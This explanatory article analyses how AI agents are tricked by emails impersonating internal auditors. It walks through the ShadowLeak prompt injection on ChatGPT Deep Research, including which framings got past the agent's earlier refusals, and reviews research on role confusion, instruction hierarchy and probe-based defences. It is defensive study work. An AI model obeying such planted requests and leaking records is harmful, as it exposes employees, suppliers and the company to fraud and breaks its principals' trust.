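# Authority impersonation in business workflows run by AI agents: when an outside message is taken for an internal audit request

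## How an outside message passes for an internal audit request

In authority impersonation, the sender of a message claims a role or permission they do not have so that the recipient will comply. Fraudsters have long done this to office staff by telephone and email. The recipient may now be an agent, a language model that acts on someone's behalf and that a company has connected to tools such as mailboxes, file stores and databases. An agent's principal is the person or organisation whose instructions it should follow. An outsider who writes like a colleague, an auditor or a compliance team can sometimes get an agent to hand over or change records without stealing a password or breaking into a system.

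OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 11, 2026) reproduces a routine-looking office email. The sender follows up on restructuring materials that the recipient supposedly raised at a meeting the week before, and lists ordinary tasks such as finalising job descriptions. Further down, the sender tells the recipient's assistant to take an employee's name and address from the inbox and submit them to a "compliance validation system", and claims that the assistant has "full authorization" to do so. The system's address led to the attacker's server. The user had asked ChatGPT only to research the day's emails and check every source related to a new-employee process. OpenAI reports that the attack worked in 50% of tests with that request.

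Researchers at the security company Radware built the email and published it on September 18, 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Click Vulnerability in ChatGPT's Agent Enables Silent Gmail Data Theft*. Their target was Deep Research, a ChatGPT mode that spends up to half an hour reading sources and then writes a report, and which users can connect to Gmail. According to Radware's *ShadowLeak*, the agent first refused a plain instruction to send personal data to an outside address, then refused again when the email presented the transfer as the user's own wish. In the version that worked, the researchers repeatedly stated that the agent had permission, gave the destination an official-sounding name, claimed that the data were public anyway, and warned that the report would be deficient without this step. They write that convincing the model that the task was legitimate was "relatively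 easy", and that most of their effort went into getting past restrictions on the tool that opens web addresses.

Radware claims a 100% success rate in repeated tests, while OpenAI reports 50% for the same email and user request. Neither company gives the number of trials. The gap may come from the date of testing or from the variant used, since Radware had several that worked. Either rate is high enough for an attacker who can email thousands of inboxes.

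The researchers reported the flaw on June 18, 2025 and sent a more reliable variant the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling them and marked it as resolved on September 3. The fix closes the reported attack on one product, but OpenAI does not present the wider problem as solved. In its post, the company compares an agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will always manage to mislead, and recommends limiting the harm a misled agent can do.

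### An accounts-payable agent works through its inbox

Suppose a manufacturer gives its accounts payable department, which pays suppliers, an agent that can read the team mailbox, query the supplier database and send replies. The agent's principals are the company, which wrote its standing instructions, and the clerk on duty, who asks it each morning to deal with the new mail. In October, a message arrives under the name of someone in internal audit. The writer asks for the supplier bank-detail file by the end of the day "for third-quarter controls testing".

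The company's mail server handles the message before the agent does. It records which machine delivered the message, runs authentication checks and writes the results into the header, a block of technical lines that mail programs normally hide. At this stage the company still has evidence of where the message came from, although that evidence concerns a domain rather than a person.

The agent then calls its mail tool, which returns the message as text. Whoever built the connector decides how much of the header to include. A simple connector passes on only the display name, subject and body, so the agent receives the words "internal audit" without the mail server's evidence for or against that claim. This is the first point at which the company loses track of the sender's identity.

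Next, the surrounding software assembles the context window, the text from which the model produces its next output. It contains the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request, descriptions of the available tools and now the email. Role labels mark each part as coming from the system (here, the company's standing instructions), the user (the clerk), a tool or the model itself. The email is correctly labeled as tool text, but that label identifies only the channel, not the author. A note from the real head of audit, a supplier's invoice and a fraudster's request would all carry the same label if they came through the mail tool. Unless the connector has supplied more information, the model can infer things about the writer only from words the writer chose.

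If the model takes the request as genuine, it produces a tool call, a structured command that the software around the model executes, asking for the supplier table. The database checks the credentials on the query, which are the agent's. The agent has permission to read the table because it needs bank details to match invoices, so the query runs. The database log will show the accounts-payable agent reading supplier records, which it does all day, and will contain nothing about the person who requested them.

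The agent attaches the file to a reply and sends it to the reply address given in the message. The reply comes from a genuine company mailbox and would pass all of the recipient's authentication checks, but no one has verified who the recipient is.

Computer security specialists call a program in this position a confused deputy, meaning that it uses its own legitimate permissions for someone who lacks them. Norm Hardy gave the standard example in 1988. A compiler, the program that turns source code into something a machine can run, had permission to write to a file of billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to write its debugging output to the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system checked whether the compiler could write to the file, but not on whose behalf it was writing.

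In the accounts-payable case, nobody checked who had sent the email (authentication) or whether that sender was allowed to have the request carried out (authorisation). The database checked the agent's identity and permissions, but not those of the email's author. Authentication alone would not have been enough, because the company could prove that the message came from a real internal auditor and still have a rule against sending bank details out by email.

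The episode is also a prompt injection, meaning text placed in content the agent reads that gets it to do something its principal did not ask for. In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into a conversation with the agent, as a customer might with a support chatbot. In indirect prompt injection, which includes the audit request, the attacker leaves the text in an email, web page or file that the agent reads while working for someone else. OpenAI recalls that in early examples an attacker could edit a Wikipedia article to include explicit instructions to visiting agents, and that models often followed them. The audit request, by contrast, need not contain any instruction addressed to a machine, and a clerk could read all of it without noticing anything odd. This makes it hard for filters to distinguish from ordinary text. OpenAI compares the filters' task to detecting a lie,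 often without the necessary context.

### Business email compromise, and what email authentication proves

Criminals routinely use this kind of fraud against people. In business email compromise, a criminal poses by email as an executive, colleague or supplier to obtain money or data. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which compiles complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), records 24,768 such complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.05 billion, or about $123,000 per complaint. Losses were similar in the two previous years, at $2.95 billion in 2023 and $2.77 billion in 2024. Only investment fraud caused larger losses in 2025, as an IC3 brochure also shows. These figures cover only reported losses, mostly from victims in the United States, and the true total is presumably larger.

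The method is usually ordinary. In August 2025 the FBI's recovery team took up the case of home buyers who, while closing, had wired more than $449,000 to an account named in an email from someone posing as their attorneys. The receiving bank still had the full amount and put it on hold. Across all types of fraud, the team froze 58% of the $1.16 billion at stake in the cases it pursued that year. No comparable procedure exists for a leaked file of bank details, because whoever receives it can copy it at once.

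Email makes impersonation easy because its original design lets a sender put any address in the "From" line. Three later standards repair part of this:

- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets a domain's owner publish a list of the servers that may send its mail. The receiving server compares the delivering machine with that list. The domain it looks up is the one in a return address that servers use among themselves, which the reader never sees and which can differ from the "From" line.
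- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a cryptographic signature. The receiving server verifies it with a key that the signing domain publishes. A valid signature shows that the domain's system signed the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts since.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) connects these checks to what the reader sees. A message passes if SPF or DKIM has succeeded for a domain that matches the one in the "From" line. The domain's owner can ask other servers to quarantine or reject mail that fails.

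A DMARC pass is therefore good evidence that mail bearing a company's exact domain came through a system the company has approved. It doesn't verify the display name, which the sender can set to anything, including "Internal Audit". The checks also can't distinguish the account's owner from a thief with the owner's password, or show whether either is allowed to have the supplier file.

### Five impostors

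The audit request could come from five quite different senders, and a defence that stops one of them may do nothing about the next.

| Impostor | What is false | SPF, DKIM and DMARC |
|---|---|---|
| Outside address with a familiar display name | The name shown to the reader | Can pass, for the outside domain |
| Lookalike domain | The domain, which differs from the company's by a letter or an added word | Can pass, because the attacker owns the domain |
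| Hijacked internal account | The person using the account | Pass |
| Text planted in a shared document | The claimed author of the text | Do not apply |
| Real employee who exceeds their role | The permission | Pass |

The table lists ways around a properly enforced DMARC policy. It omits outright forgery of the company's own domain because such a policy stops most of it.

The familiar display name is the crudest of the five, and its success depends heavily on whether the agent sees the address behind the name. In *ClawSafety*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with access to its user's files and mail. They placed a hostile email that appeared to come from a trusted colleague among legitimate ones, and ran forty such cases on each of five models. The agent completed the harmful action in 45% of cases with Claude Sonnet 4.6,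 the lowest rate, and 75% with GPT-5.1, the highest. While developing the cases, they found that the agents always rejected requests from unknown addresses, however the request was framed. Newer models have since replaced the ones they tested, so the percentages may have changed. Even so, a vendor's test that uses only strangers' addresses will make an agent look far safer than it is against a message that seems to come from a colleague.

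A lookalike domain is an outside domain whose name closely resembles the company's own. The mail server treats it like any other outside domain with valid authentication records. A program that compares it character by character with the company's domain will always catch the difference, but a person reading quickly may miss it, and a language model reading the address as text may or may not notice it.

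A message sent from a hijacked account comes from a genuine address. Barracuda, an email-security company, simulated such an attack in August 2026, as Chadha reported in *Your email knows where your money is*. The attacker started with one employee's compromised account and used Microsoft's Copilot assistant to work out who ran the company and to draft a phishing email that continued an existing conversation in the employee's style. The chief executive clicked on the link. Using the chief executive's mailbox, the attacker had Copilot summarise recent financial mail, found a pending transfer of $247,500 and asked the finance team to change the account number. The team changed it. The money was part of the exercise, and the mistake was made by people rather than an agent. But security systems missed the whole sequence because every message came from a legitimate, correctly authenticated account,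 according to ThaiCERT's *AI-Linked Email Accounts Could Become a New Insider Threat in Organizations*. An accounts-payable agent that trusted internal addresses would have had no more information for judging the request than the finance team had.

An attacker can also plant the request for supplier data outside the mailbox, such as in a shared procedures file, a calendar invitation or a comment on a record, where the agent finds it during other work. Radware demonstrated its attack through Gmail but argues that the same pattern applies to the other sources Deep Research could read, including Google Drive, SharePoint, Outlook calendars and Microsoft Teams. Planted text can look more official than an email because it is already inside the company's own systems.

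The fifth impostor writes from their own account under their own name. This could be a purchasing manager who wants to know what competing suppliers charge, or an auditor assigned to review travel expenses who also asks for bank details. Because the sender's identity is real, authentication succeeds. Only an authorisation check can catch this case, and it requires a written record of who may have which information.

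### Why audit works as a pretext

An accounts-payable clerk would find most requests for a complete file of supplier bank details strange, but such a request is normal from an auditor. Auditors test controls by checking whether a safeguard operated during a given period, such as whether a second person approved each change to a supplier's account number. They ask for the full list because they need it to draw a fair sample.

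Auditors also work outside the usual chain of command. Internal audit commonly answers to the board's audit committee to stay independent of the managers it examines. A clerk's supervisor may therefore know nothing about a real request, and lack of notice is weak evidence that a request is fake. External auditors write from their own firm's domain, so even an outside address may not look suspicious. Auditors expect prompt answers because quarterly work has deadlines, and few employees want to delay an audit.

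An impostor benefits from all of this. The impostor also asks for information rather than a payment, so the request may avoid the approvals that a company requires for moving money. A supplier file is still valuable to criminals who are after money, because it shows whom the company pays and into which accounts, which is most of what someone needs to write a convincing false invoice later. A clerk with ten years in the department might call the auditors, or might remember that they had finished there in September, but the agent has that information only if someone has given it access.

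*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) describes a test that used a related pretext. Testers playing the attacker (a red team) wrote to an email assistant that a compliance-training cycle could not close until the department head sent an acknowledgement for the audit trail. The thread contained a forged earlier email in which the assistant's own user seemed to say that the assistant handled such acknowledgements. The assistant repeated this permission and offered to send the reply, but it made no tool call. The testers gave the attempt six points out of ten. They judged the forged permission too narrow to cover the requested action, which suggests that the assistant considered what the permission allowed but did not doubt that it was real. This was a single attempt from a longer series, so it does not show how often assistants fail this way.

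### What attackers have sent so far

Criminals have begun to aim phishing emails at AI assistants as well as people. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported Barracuda's analysis of one such campaign, published on October 7, 2026. Each message contained a password-protected attachment for the recipient and hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. The password was in the body of the email, but the protection made the attachment hard for security software to inspect. The hidden instructions could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when it summarised the inbox, and a user who had ignored the email might then open it on the assistant's advice. The sample resembled internal correspondence because its "From" and "To" fields showed the same mailbox. It also came from a public-sector domain, which helped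 it past filters that rely on a sender's reputation.

Of the other real-world examples Barracuda described, an invoice email is closest to the accounts-payable case. Hidden text in the email instructed the summarising assistant to add a false priority item about changing a vendor's payment details, so that an employee would wire money to the attacker. This attack can work even if the assistant has no access to the bank or the supplier database, as long as the employee trusts its summary. Barracuda recommends, among other measures, stripping invisible text before a model reads it and requiring human approval for payments and vendor changes. Stripping would help against this invoice but not against the audit request, because the request's author has no reason to hide any of the text.

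Barracuda, which sells email security, did not say how widespread the campaign was. Two other reports nonetheless put accounts departments at the centre of current fraud, though both describe attacks on people rather than AI agents. Mondaq's *The Attacker Is The AI Now* relays an account of a campaign, tracked by Microsoft researchers, that sent more than a million personalised emails to accounts-payable staff between August 3 and 5, 2026. Each email appeared in a fabricated thread with one of the recipient's executives and claimed that the company owed just under $50,000 for a software subscription. SecurityWeek's *3 Charged in Scheme to Use AI to Impersonate CEOs and Attorneys* (2026) reports that prosecutors have charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and attorneys and steal about $129 million, often by approaching accounting departments.

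News coverage since June 2026 includes no documented real loss from a fake audit request to an agent. The nearest evidence is experiments such as Radware's and phishing tests by the security company Varonis, which compromised user data through an OpenClaw agent, as Fadilpašić reported in *OpenClaw AI agent tricked into phishing attacks, with user data compromised* (2026). The lack of a public case is weak reassurance, because FBI figures would not separate out such a loss. The FBI labeled 135 complaints of business email compromise in 2025 as AI-related, with losses of $30.3 million, but it describes criminals who used AI to write messages or clone voices. Its tables have no category for victims whose own agent was deceived by the message, so such a loss could already be included in the $3.05 billion recorded for business email compromise in general.

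## The view that models judge who is speaking by how the text sounds

The audit request reached the accounts-payable agent correctly labeled as tool text, which developers train models to use as information and not to obey. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, argue that models don't reliably use the label to tell where text came from. They say a model infers who is speaking largely from cues the writer controls, such as style, vocabulary or a statement that the text comes from the user. In what they call role confusion, the model internally treats text that imitates a role as coming from that role, regardless of its label, and the text gains that role's authority.

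An agent that sends out the supplier file might have recognised the request as an email and complied anyway, or it might have treated the request as an order from the clerk. The two failures look the same from outside. If the second is the usual one, a rule such as "never obey instructions in emails" will often fail, because the model won't apply it to text it mistakes for the clerk's.

### The instruction hierarchy

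A language model receives everything as one sequence of tokens, which are words and word fragments. Ye and colleagues recall that early users had to type cues such as "User:" and "Assistant:" to get an answer, since a model given a bare question might continue with another question. Developers later had software insert role labels. In modern models, special tokens mark the boundaries between messages. Ordinary text cannot produce these tokens, so typing the same characters into an email yields only ordinary tokens.

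Labels alone did not settle whom a model should obey. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* that early models learned to follow instructions, but not which ones to follow when several conflicted. In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed the instruction hierarchy, which trains models to rank system instructions above the user's and to treat tool content as information rather than commands. They generated prompts in which instructions of different rank conflicted, and trained GPT-3.5 Turbo further to follow the higher-ranked one. Zeng (2025) reports in *Who is In Charge?* that the model then kept to the intended order more often and resisted prompt injection better. OpenAI included the same ranking in its 2024 Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

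The hierarchy works only if the model can identify who gave each instruction. Edelman and colleagues note that even a two-layer network could do this by finding the last genuine boundary marker and reading the role name after it. But ordinary training provides no particular incentive to learn that rule. In most training conversations, text labeled as the user's also reads like a person asking for something, and text labeled as a tool's reads like a web page or a table. A model that infers the role from the wording therefore gets the same answers as one that reads the label, until someone makes the wording and the label disagree.

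*Control Illusion* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the six models it tested followed the hierarchy poorly. The experiment added pairs of incompatible formatting instructions to 100 everyday writing tasks, such as answering entirely in English and entirely in French. One instruction went in the system message and the other in the user's. Given a single instruction, the models followed it in 75% to 91% of cases. When the two conflicted, they followed the system's instruction in only 10% to 46% of cases on average, depending on the model. Telling the model that it must always follow the system's constraint helped some models, but the best result was 64%, from GPT-4o on the simpler prompts. The models date from 2024, and a formatting conflict is very different from a request that could leak a file. The experiment also can't identify the cause, because a model that misjudges an instruction's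 source and one that disregards it produce the same output.

### How a role probe works

To separate the two explanations, Ye and colleagues measured what happens inside the model before it produces any output. For each token it processes, a model computes a long list of numbers called the hidden state. A probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property of the text from the hidden state, in this case the role the text belongs to.

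To train such a probe, the researchers took 250 passages of ordinary web text and made five copies of each, labeled as system text, user text, the model's own reasoning, the model's answer to the user, and tool output. Because the words were identical in all five copies, the probe could learn only the label's effect on the hidden state. In ordinary conversations, user text carries the user label and also sounds like a user, so a probe trained on them could score well by learning the style alone, and nobody could tell which cue it had learned. The researchers also left out the hidden states of the label tokens and added filler so that a passage's position would not reveal its role. They accepted a probe only if it also identified roles in real conversations, which were not in its training data.

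The probe gives each token a probability for every role. For a token t with hidden state h_t, the researchers define

Userness(t) = P(user | h_t),

and they define "Toolness" and the scores for the other roles in the same way.

The researchers first tested this on a short conversation about growing tomatoes with gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model whose weights (its internal numbers) anyone can download and inspect. The passages in which the model reasoned to itself scored 85% on the reasoning role with correct labels and 83% with all labels removed. When the researchers labeled the whole conversation as the user's, those passages still scored 85%, and their Userness was 2%. The probe had learned only from labels, yet it responded to style, which suggests that the model represents "labeled as reasoning" and "sounds like reasoning" in much the same way.

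The next test is closer to an email agent's situation. The researchers sampled 200 real conversations and relabeled everything in them as tool output, so text written by users carried the same label as an email that an agent reads through its mail tool.

| Model | Userness, user label | Userness, tool label | Toolness, tool label |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% |
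| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% |

User-style text kept a Userness of 76% to 88% under a tool label. If the label decided the matter, Userness would have fallen to about zero and Toolness would have risen to about 100%. The wrong label lowered Userness by between 3 and 12 percentage points, so labels have a small influence. The pattern held from the early layers of each network to the late ones.

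### From a misread role to a leaked file

A misreading matters for security only if it changes what the model does. The strongest causal evidence comes from texts that imitated the style of a model's private reasoning. Ye and colleagues had another model reword each text to remove that style while keeping the argument the same. Attack success fell from 61% to 10%. On gpt-oss-20b, the probe's reasoning score for these passages fell from 79% to 29%, and their Userness rose to 63%, correctly, since they were in the user's message. The argument itself had evidently contributed little. But the researchers acknowledge that a model's private reasoning has an unusually recognisable style, and that users have no such common style.

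For commands hidden in tool output, the researchers therefore kept the command fixed and varied the text around it, using 212 templates. The command told the agent to send a file of simulated credentials to an outside address. Some templates contained a statement of whose text it was, some imitated the formatting of other models' conversations, and some contained only irrelevant text. The researchers placed the result in one of ten Wikipedia articles and asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b to summarise the article. They measured Userness on the command alone, so any change reflected how the surrounding text affected the way the model registered the command.

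Templates with a claim that the text came from the user were 24% of the total but made up all of the top 5% by Userness. Such a claim alone was therefore enough to move the command towards the position in the model's internal states that a genuine user label produces. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent leaked the file 2% of the time in the lowest band of Userness and 70% of the time in the highest, with a nearly steady rise between them.

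The link between Userness and leaks is not fully explained by templates that claim to speak for the user being better attacks. The researchers fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of success while holding the others fixed. With the declared role held constant, the coefficient for Userness was 6.01, so ten extra percentage points of Userness multiply the odds of a leak by about 1.8. The declared role had a separate, smaller effect.

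The experiment varied declarations and formatting, so it supports the claim that writers can forge the cues a model relies on, but it provides little evidence about tone. It also tested only one model, gpt-oss-20b, which is unusually vulnerable to prompt injection. In an earlier test in the same paper, ordinary prompt injections worked on gpt-oss-20b in 26% of attempts, compared with 0% to 2% on the five other models.

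A model can refuse a planted command because it recognises the text as tool output, or because the command resembles attacks in its training data. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mostly on the second, and point to human testers who routinely reach success rates near 100% against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. A model that has only learned to recognise attacks has no protection against a message that doesn't look like one, such as a polite request that claims to come from internal audit.

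### Newer models and other probes

Edelman and colleagues, writing in October 2026, tested more recent models with planted text that imitated the wording and formatting of a user's message. They compared how often each model carried out a harmful instruction from its real user with how often it carried out the same instruction when a tool returned it. On office tasks from AgentDojo, a standard test environment for prompt injection, Claude Opus 5 complied 28.6% of the time when the instruction came from the user and 29.7% when it came from a tool. For GPT-5.4 the figures were 49.8% and 47.8%. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 distinguished the two sources somewhat better, following the planted instruction about two-thirds as often as the user's. In a simpler environment built by the researchers, where the planted tasks were as harmless as the real ones, the planted text succeeded more than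 95% of the time against every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 72.5%.

These results extend well beyond one weak model, but the attacker had an advantage because the researchers let planted text through without filtering or altering any characters. A careful mail connector could block some of the imitation.

Edelman and colleagues also asked models directly who had sent a given passage, using some conversations with misleading wording and others with misleading formatting around neutral text. Both kinds often fooled every model, but some models relied more on wording and others more on formatting. The view that models judge the speaker by how the text sounds is therefore too narrow, because sound is only one of several cues that can be forged. Edelman and colleagues cite a separate 2026 study by Laddha and colleagues with similar findings for open models. An ordinary audit email doesn't imitate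 any formatting, so experiments in which formatting helps mislead the model probably overstate how much of the user's authority a model would give such an email.

A partial replication of the probes produced weaker results. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) rebuilt them on a Qwen and a Gemma model and measured how strongly untrusted passages in user messages registered as system text. When used to detect prompt injection, this measure had AUROC values between 0.63 and 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this analysis exploratory, and it adapts the method rather than repeating the original test on tool output.

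Leong (2026), in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, tests whether models have any general representation of where text came from. Leong's probes on four open-weight models could tell system text, user text, stored memories and retrieved documents apart with 97.5% to 100% accuracy, where guessing would give 25%. Accuracy fell to chance when Leong removed the role markers and delimiters, so the probes had evidently learned formatting.

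A stricter test tried to exclude such surface cues. Leong built 2,160 prompts for each of two models, balancing the source of an instruction against its grammar, position, quotation marks and content. Probes again distinguished user from retrieved text almost perfectly, but they distinguished two phrasings attributed to the same source equally well, so they may have detected only the choice of words. A probe trained on first-person attributions did no better than chance on third-person ones, and the reverse also failed. The signal at the earliest layer, which probably reflects individual words, was strong enough to trigger a stopping rule that Leong had set in advance. Leong therefore calls the result uninterpretable, meaning that it neither supports nor rules out an abstract sense of provenance. The paper was released without data or code, so others can't yet check the analysis.

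Leong looked for an abstract sense of source and did not find one, which fits role confusion well. But Leong could decode the markers almost perfectly, which fits less well with one of the stronger claims by Ye and colleagues, that the boundary between roles does not exist in the model's internal states. Some information about the label evidently survives there, at least in Leong's four models. A more careful reading is that style outweighs the label in the part of the hidden state that the role probe measures, while traces of the label remain elsewhere. Neither study establishes whether the model uses the style or the label when it chooses a tool.

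Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, provide the most direct evidence on that point. In their prompts, the user asked the model either to carry out a short command or to summarise a note containing the same command. The researchers also varied the quotation marks, and in the strictest test they reversed the link between formatting and role that had held in training. Probes still distinguished the two cases, with an AUROC of 0.92 on both Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, while a classifier given only surface features did no better than chance. So models do represent a distinction between instructions and data that doesn't depend on punctuation alone. But all the text came from the user, whose request determined whether the command was an instruction or data, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can tell the user from an impostor.

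The researchers then altered the hidden state by taking pairs of prompts that called for different tools and swapping only the component that encoded instruction versus data. In layers 18 to 22 of Qwen-2.5-7B, this changed the chosen tool in 82% to 98% of cases, while swapping everything except that component changed it in 4% to 7%. In layers 8 to 16, swapping the component never changed the choice, although probes could already detect the distinction there. On a set of simulated attacks, damping the component at a later layer cut the success rate from 46% to 26% without harming ordinary work. Internal role signals can therefore affect actions, but a probe may detect one at a layer where altering it has no effect. Ye and colleagues varied the text and found that Userness and leaks rose together. Userness strongly predicts leaks, but they inferred its causal role without changing it directly.

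### Training models to keep roles apart

If models confuse roles because they rely on forgeable cues, training could try to make them rely mainly on the genuine cue. Attempts so far have tended to replace one shortcut with another. Edelman and colleagues found that training a small artificial model against misleading wording made it ignore wording and rely more on misleading formatting. They then trained Qwen3.5-27B to resist deceptive wording, but it remained vulnerable to deceptive formatting. Ye and colleagues cite earlier work by Wang and colleagues (2025) in which models trained to separate roles had learned to rely on position in the text instead. Ye and colleagues' own probes suggest that position also affects what gpt-oss-20b treats as system text. Unlabeled text near the beginning registered as system text, while a correctly labeled system message placed later scored about 5%.

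Other researchers have changed the architecture. Some add a role signal to every token, so that the label doesn't fade as a message gets longer. Others leave numerical gaps between messages or feed each role to the model as a separate stream. Edelman and colleagues, who review these designs, write that all of them are reported to improve resistance to prompt injection, but that none has been tested on text with forged boundary markers.

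Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes, has improved models' behaviour, but it is unclear what changes inside them. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2026) describes training models to reason about which instruction takes priority. The trained models handled conflicts between instructions about 20 percentage points better, and attack success fell by up to 20 points, even on kinds of attack that the training had not included. These gains could come from perceiving roles more accurately or from recognising more suspicious patterns. Running role probes before and after training would help to tell which.

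Another approach is to detect the model's confusion without correcting it. Edelman and colleagues trained probes on conversations made of random tokens and flagged any tool output that registered as the user's. The probes separated clean examples from impersonations almost perfectly, with fewer false alarms than earlier methods. But this method only detects mismatches between a text's label and the role the model perceives, so it would miss a case where the model correctly registers the audit request as an email and sends the supplier file anyway.

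### From imitating a user to imitating an auditor

None of the role labels in these experiments stands for an auditor, a colleague or a supplier. Ye and colleagues probed five roles on four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and their agent experiment tested commands that passed for the user's. It is reasonable to infer that corporate style works the same way if requests in confident office prose resemble the instructions users give, but confirming this would require measuring the Userness of such requests.

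*Control Illusion* contains the closest behavioural test of social authority. Geng and colleagues put two conflicting formatting instructions in a single user message and attributed one to a chief executive and the other to an intern. Two other versions paired the journal *Nature* with a personal blog, and a majority of experts with a minority. Among the responses that obeyed exactly one instruction, the researchers counted how often that instruction came from the higher-ranked source.

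| Model | System over user | Executive over intern | *Nature* over blog | Majority over minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 14.4% | 54.0% | 57.3% | 65.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23.6% | 32.4% | 36.8% | 62.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47.5% | 70.0% | 73.2% | 77.8% |

Every social framing produced a higher figure than the system and user labels. The researchers suggest that models learn social ranks from the human writing they first train on, but learn role labels later and only superficially.

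The comparison is weaker than it appears. The two instructions swapped ranks across the prompts, so a model that ignored the framing should score around 50%. GPT-4o-mini clearly favoured the executive, Qwen-7B hardly did, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed the intern more often. Only the appeal to a majority moved all three models in the expected direction. The low scores in the first column show models following the user's message, which also contained the task. Both social instructions came in one message under one label, so the experiment never set a claim of authority against a role label. An audit email does, because its claim of authority arrives under a tool label.

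Other work on social authority is mixed. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) treats deference to credentials as an established bias. It studies this bias in three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters by attributing wrong hints on medical questions to people of varying expertise. But *Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026) reports that descriptions of credentials alone had almost no effect, with a 6% asymmetry that could easily be chance. Models responded more when the prompt told them that they were the junior and should give the senior partner's judgment significant weight. The paper concludes that models follow explicit instructions about rank more than implied status. If that holds for agents, the words "internal audit" in a signature may influence them less than a sentence claiming that they have permission.

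Zeng gives a reason to doubt that the two kinds of authority share a mechanism. Zeng trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B to predict which instruction the model would obey in an enlarged version of the same formatting conflicts. The hidden-state directions for executives, experts and majorities resembled one another but were nearly unrelated to the direction that predicted the outcome of system-versus-user conflicts. So an auditor's claim could sway a model without the model representing the text as the user's. The study covers one small model and a harmless task, but it is the only one of these studies that compares the two mechanisms inside the same network.

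Radware's tests of Deep Research are also hard to explain by a simple extension of role confusion. The agent refused an earlier version that invoked the user's own wish but complied with one that stressed permission. If success depended on passing for the user, the earlier version should have done better. However, Radware measured nothing inside the model, and OpenAI may have trained it to recognise the earlier version's cruder wording.

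The clerk's instructions could also explain compliance, because dealing with the new mail means doing some of what colleagues ask. Even an agent that identified every role correctly, and so knew that the audit request was an email, would have to decide whether answering it was part of the job. An experiment could separate this explanation from role confusion by keeping the request and the clerk's instructions fixed, varying only how much the email reads like real audit correspondence, and recording both Userness and compliance. If compliance rose while Userness stayed low, role confusion would not be the cause. Ye and colleagues list as an open question whether role confusion accounts for kinds of prompt injection beyond the two they tested.

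## The view that agents comply because the request fits the workplace

A rival explanation starts with the accounts-payable agent's job, which requires it to act on some emailed requests, such as a supplier's question about when an invoice will be paid or a colleague's request for a copy of a receipt. Every email carries the same role label, so the label can't help the agent choose which requests to act on. According to this explanation, the agent instead judges requests by whether they are normal for the workplace, and it complies with the supposed audit request because auditors do ask accounts departments for supplier lists.

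Under role confusion, the model misidentifies whose words it is reading. Here it correctly identifies the words as coming from an email, but misjudges whether an auditor sent it and whether that auditor may have the file. More reliable role labels would correct only the role confusion.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, published in May 2026, makes the most developed case for this view. One of its examples is an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The agent should process the refund only if the department head really did approve it. A defence that stops the agent from relying on anything in the email will block refunds based on false claims, but also every refund the department head has approved.

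### The five parts of a request

The paper builds on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In this theory, sharing information is appropriate if it follows the norms of the setting. A laboratory may send a patient's test result to the patient's doctor but not to the patient's employer, although the result is the same. Five parameters describe each flow of information:

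- the sender, who starts the flow;
- the receiver, who obtains the information;
- the subject, whose information it is;
- the information type;
- the transmission principle, which is the condition that permits the flow, such as consent or a legal duty.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* applies these parameters to anything an agent does in response to what it reads. The sender becomes the person who originated the request, and the information type includes the requested action. The transmission principle becomes the authority for the action, which depends mainly on what the user has delegated. The agent must also judge whether the action is legitimate, for example whether it serves the user's interests and protects third parties.

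The paper then defines prompt injection as a violation of contextual integrity. In many known attacks, the attacker supplies a false value for one parameter, and the action would be appropriate if that value were true. Text disguised as a system message gives a false sender, while an invented approval gives a false transmission principle. In this scheme, role confusion is one way of getting the sender wrong.

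For the supplier file, suppose the company lets internal auditors have bank details when the approved audit plan includes a test that needs them.

| Parameter | Real auditor | Impostor | What the email's text establishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sender | A member of internal audit | An outsider | The name the writer chose |
| Receiver | The auditor | The outsider | At most an address, not who reads its mail |
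| Subject | The suppliers | The suppliers | The suppliers |
| Information type | Bank details | Bank details | Bank details |
| Transmission principle | The company's rule, because the plan includes the test | None | The writer's claim to be entitled to the file |

The two emails can match word for word. Their text is enough to identify the subject and the information type, but it can't prove who the sender or the receiver is. Even if the sender's identity were proven, the transmission principle would still be uncertain, as with the auditor assigned only to travel expenses. The audit plan could show whether the test exists, but it isn't part of the message.

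### The argument that some failures are unavoidable

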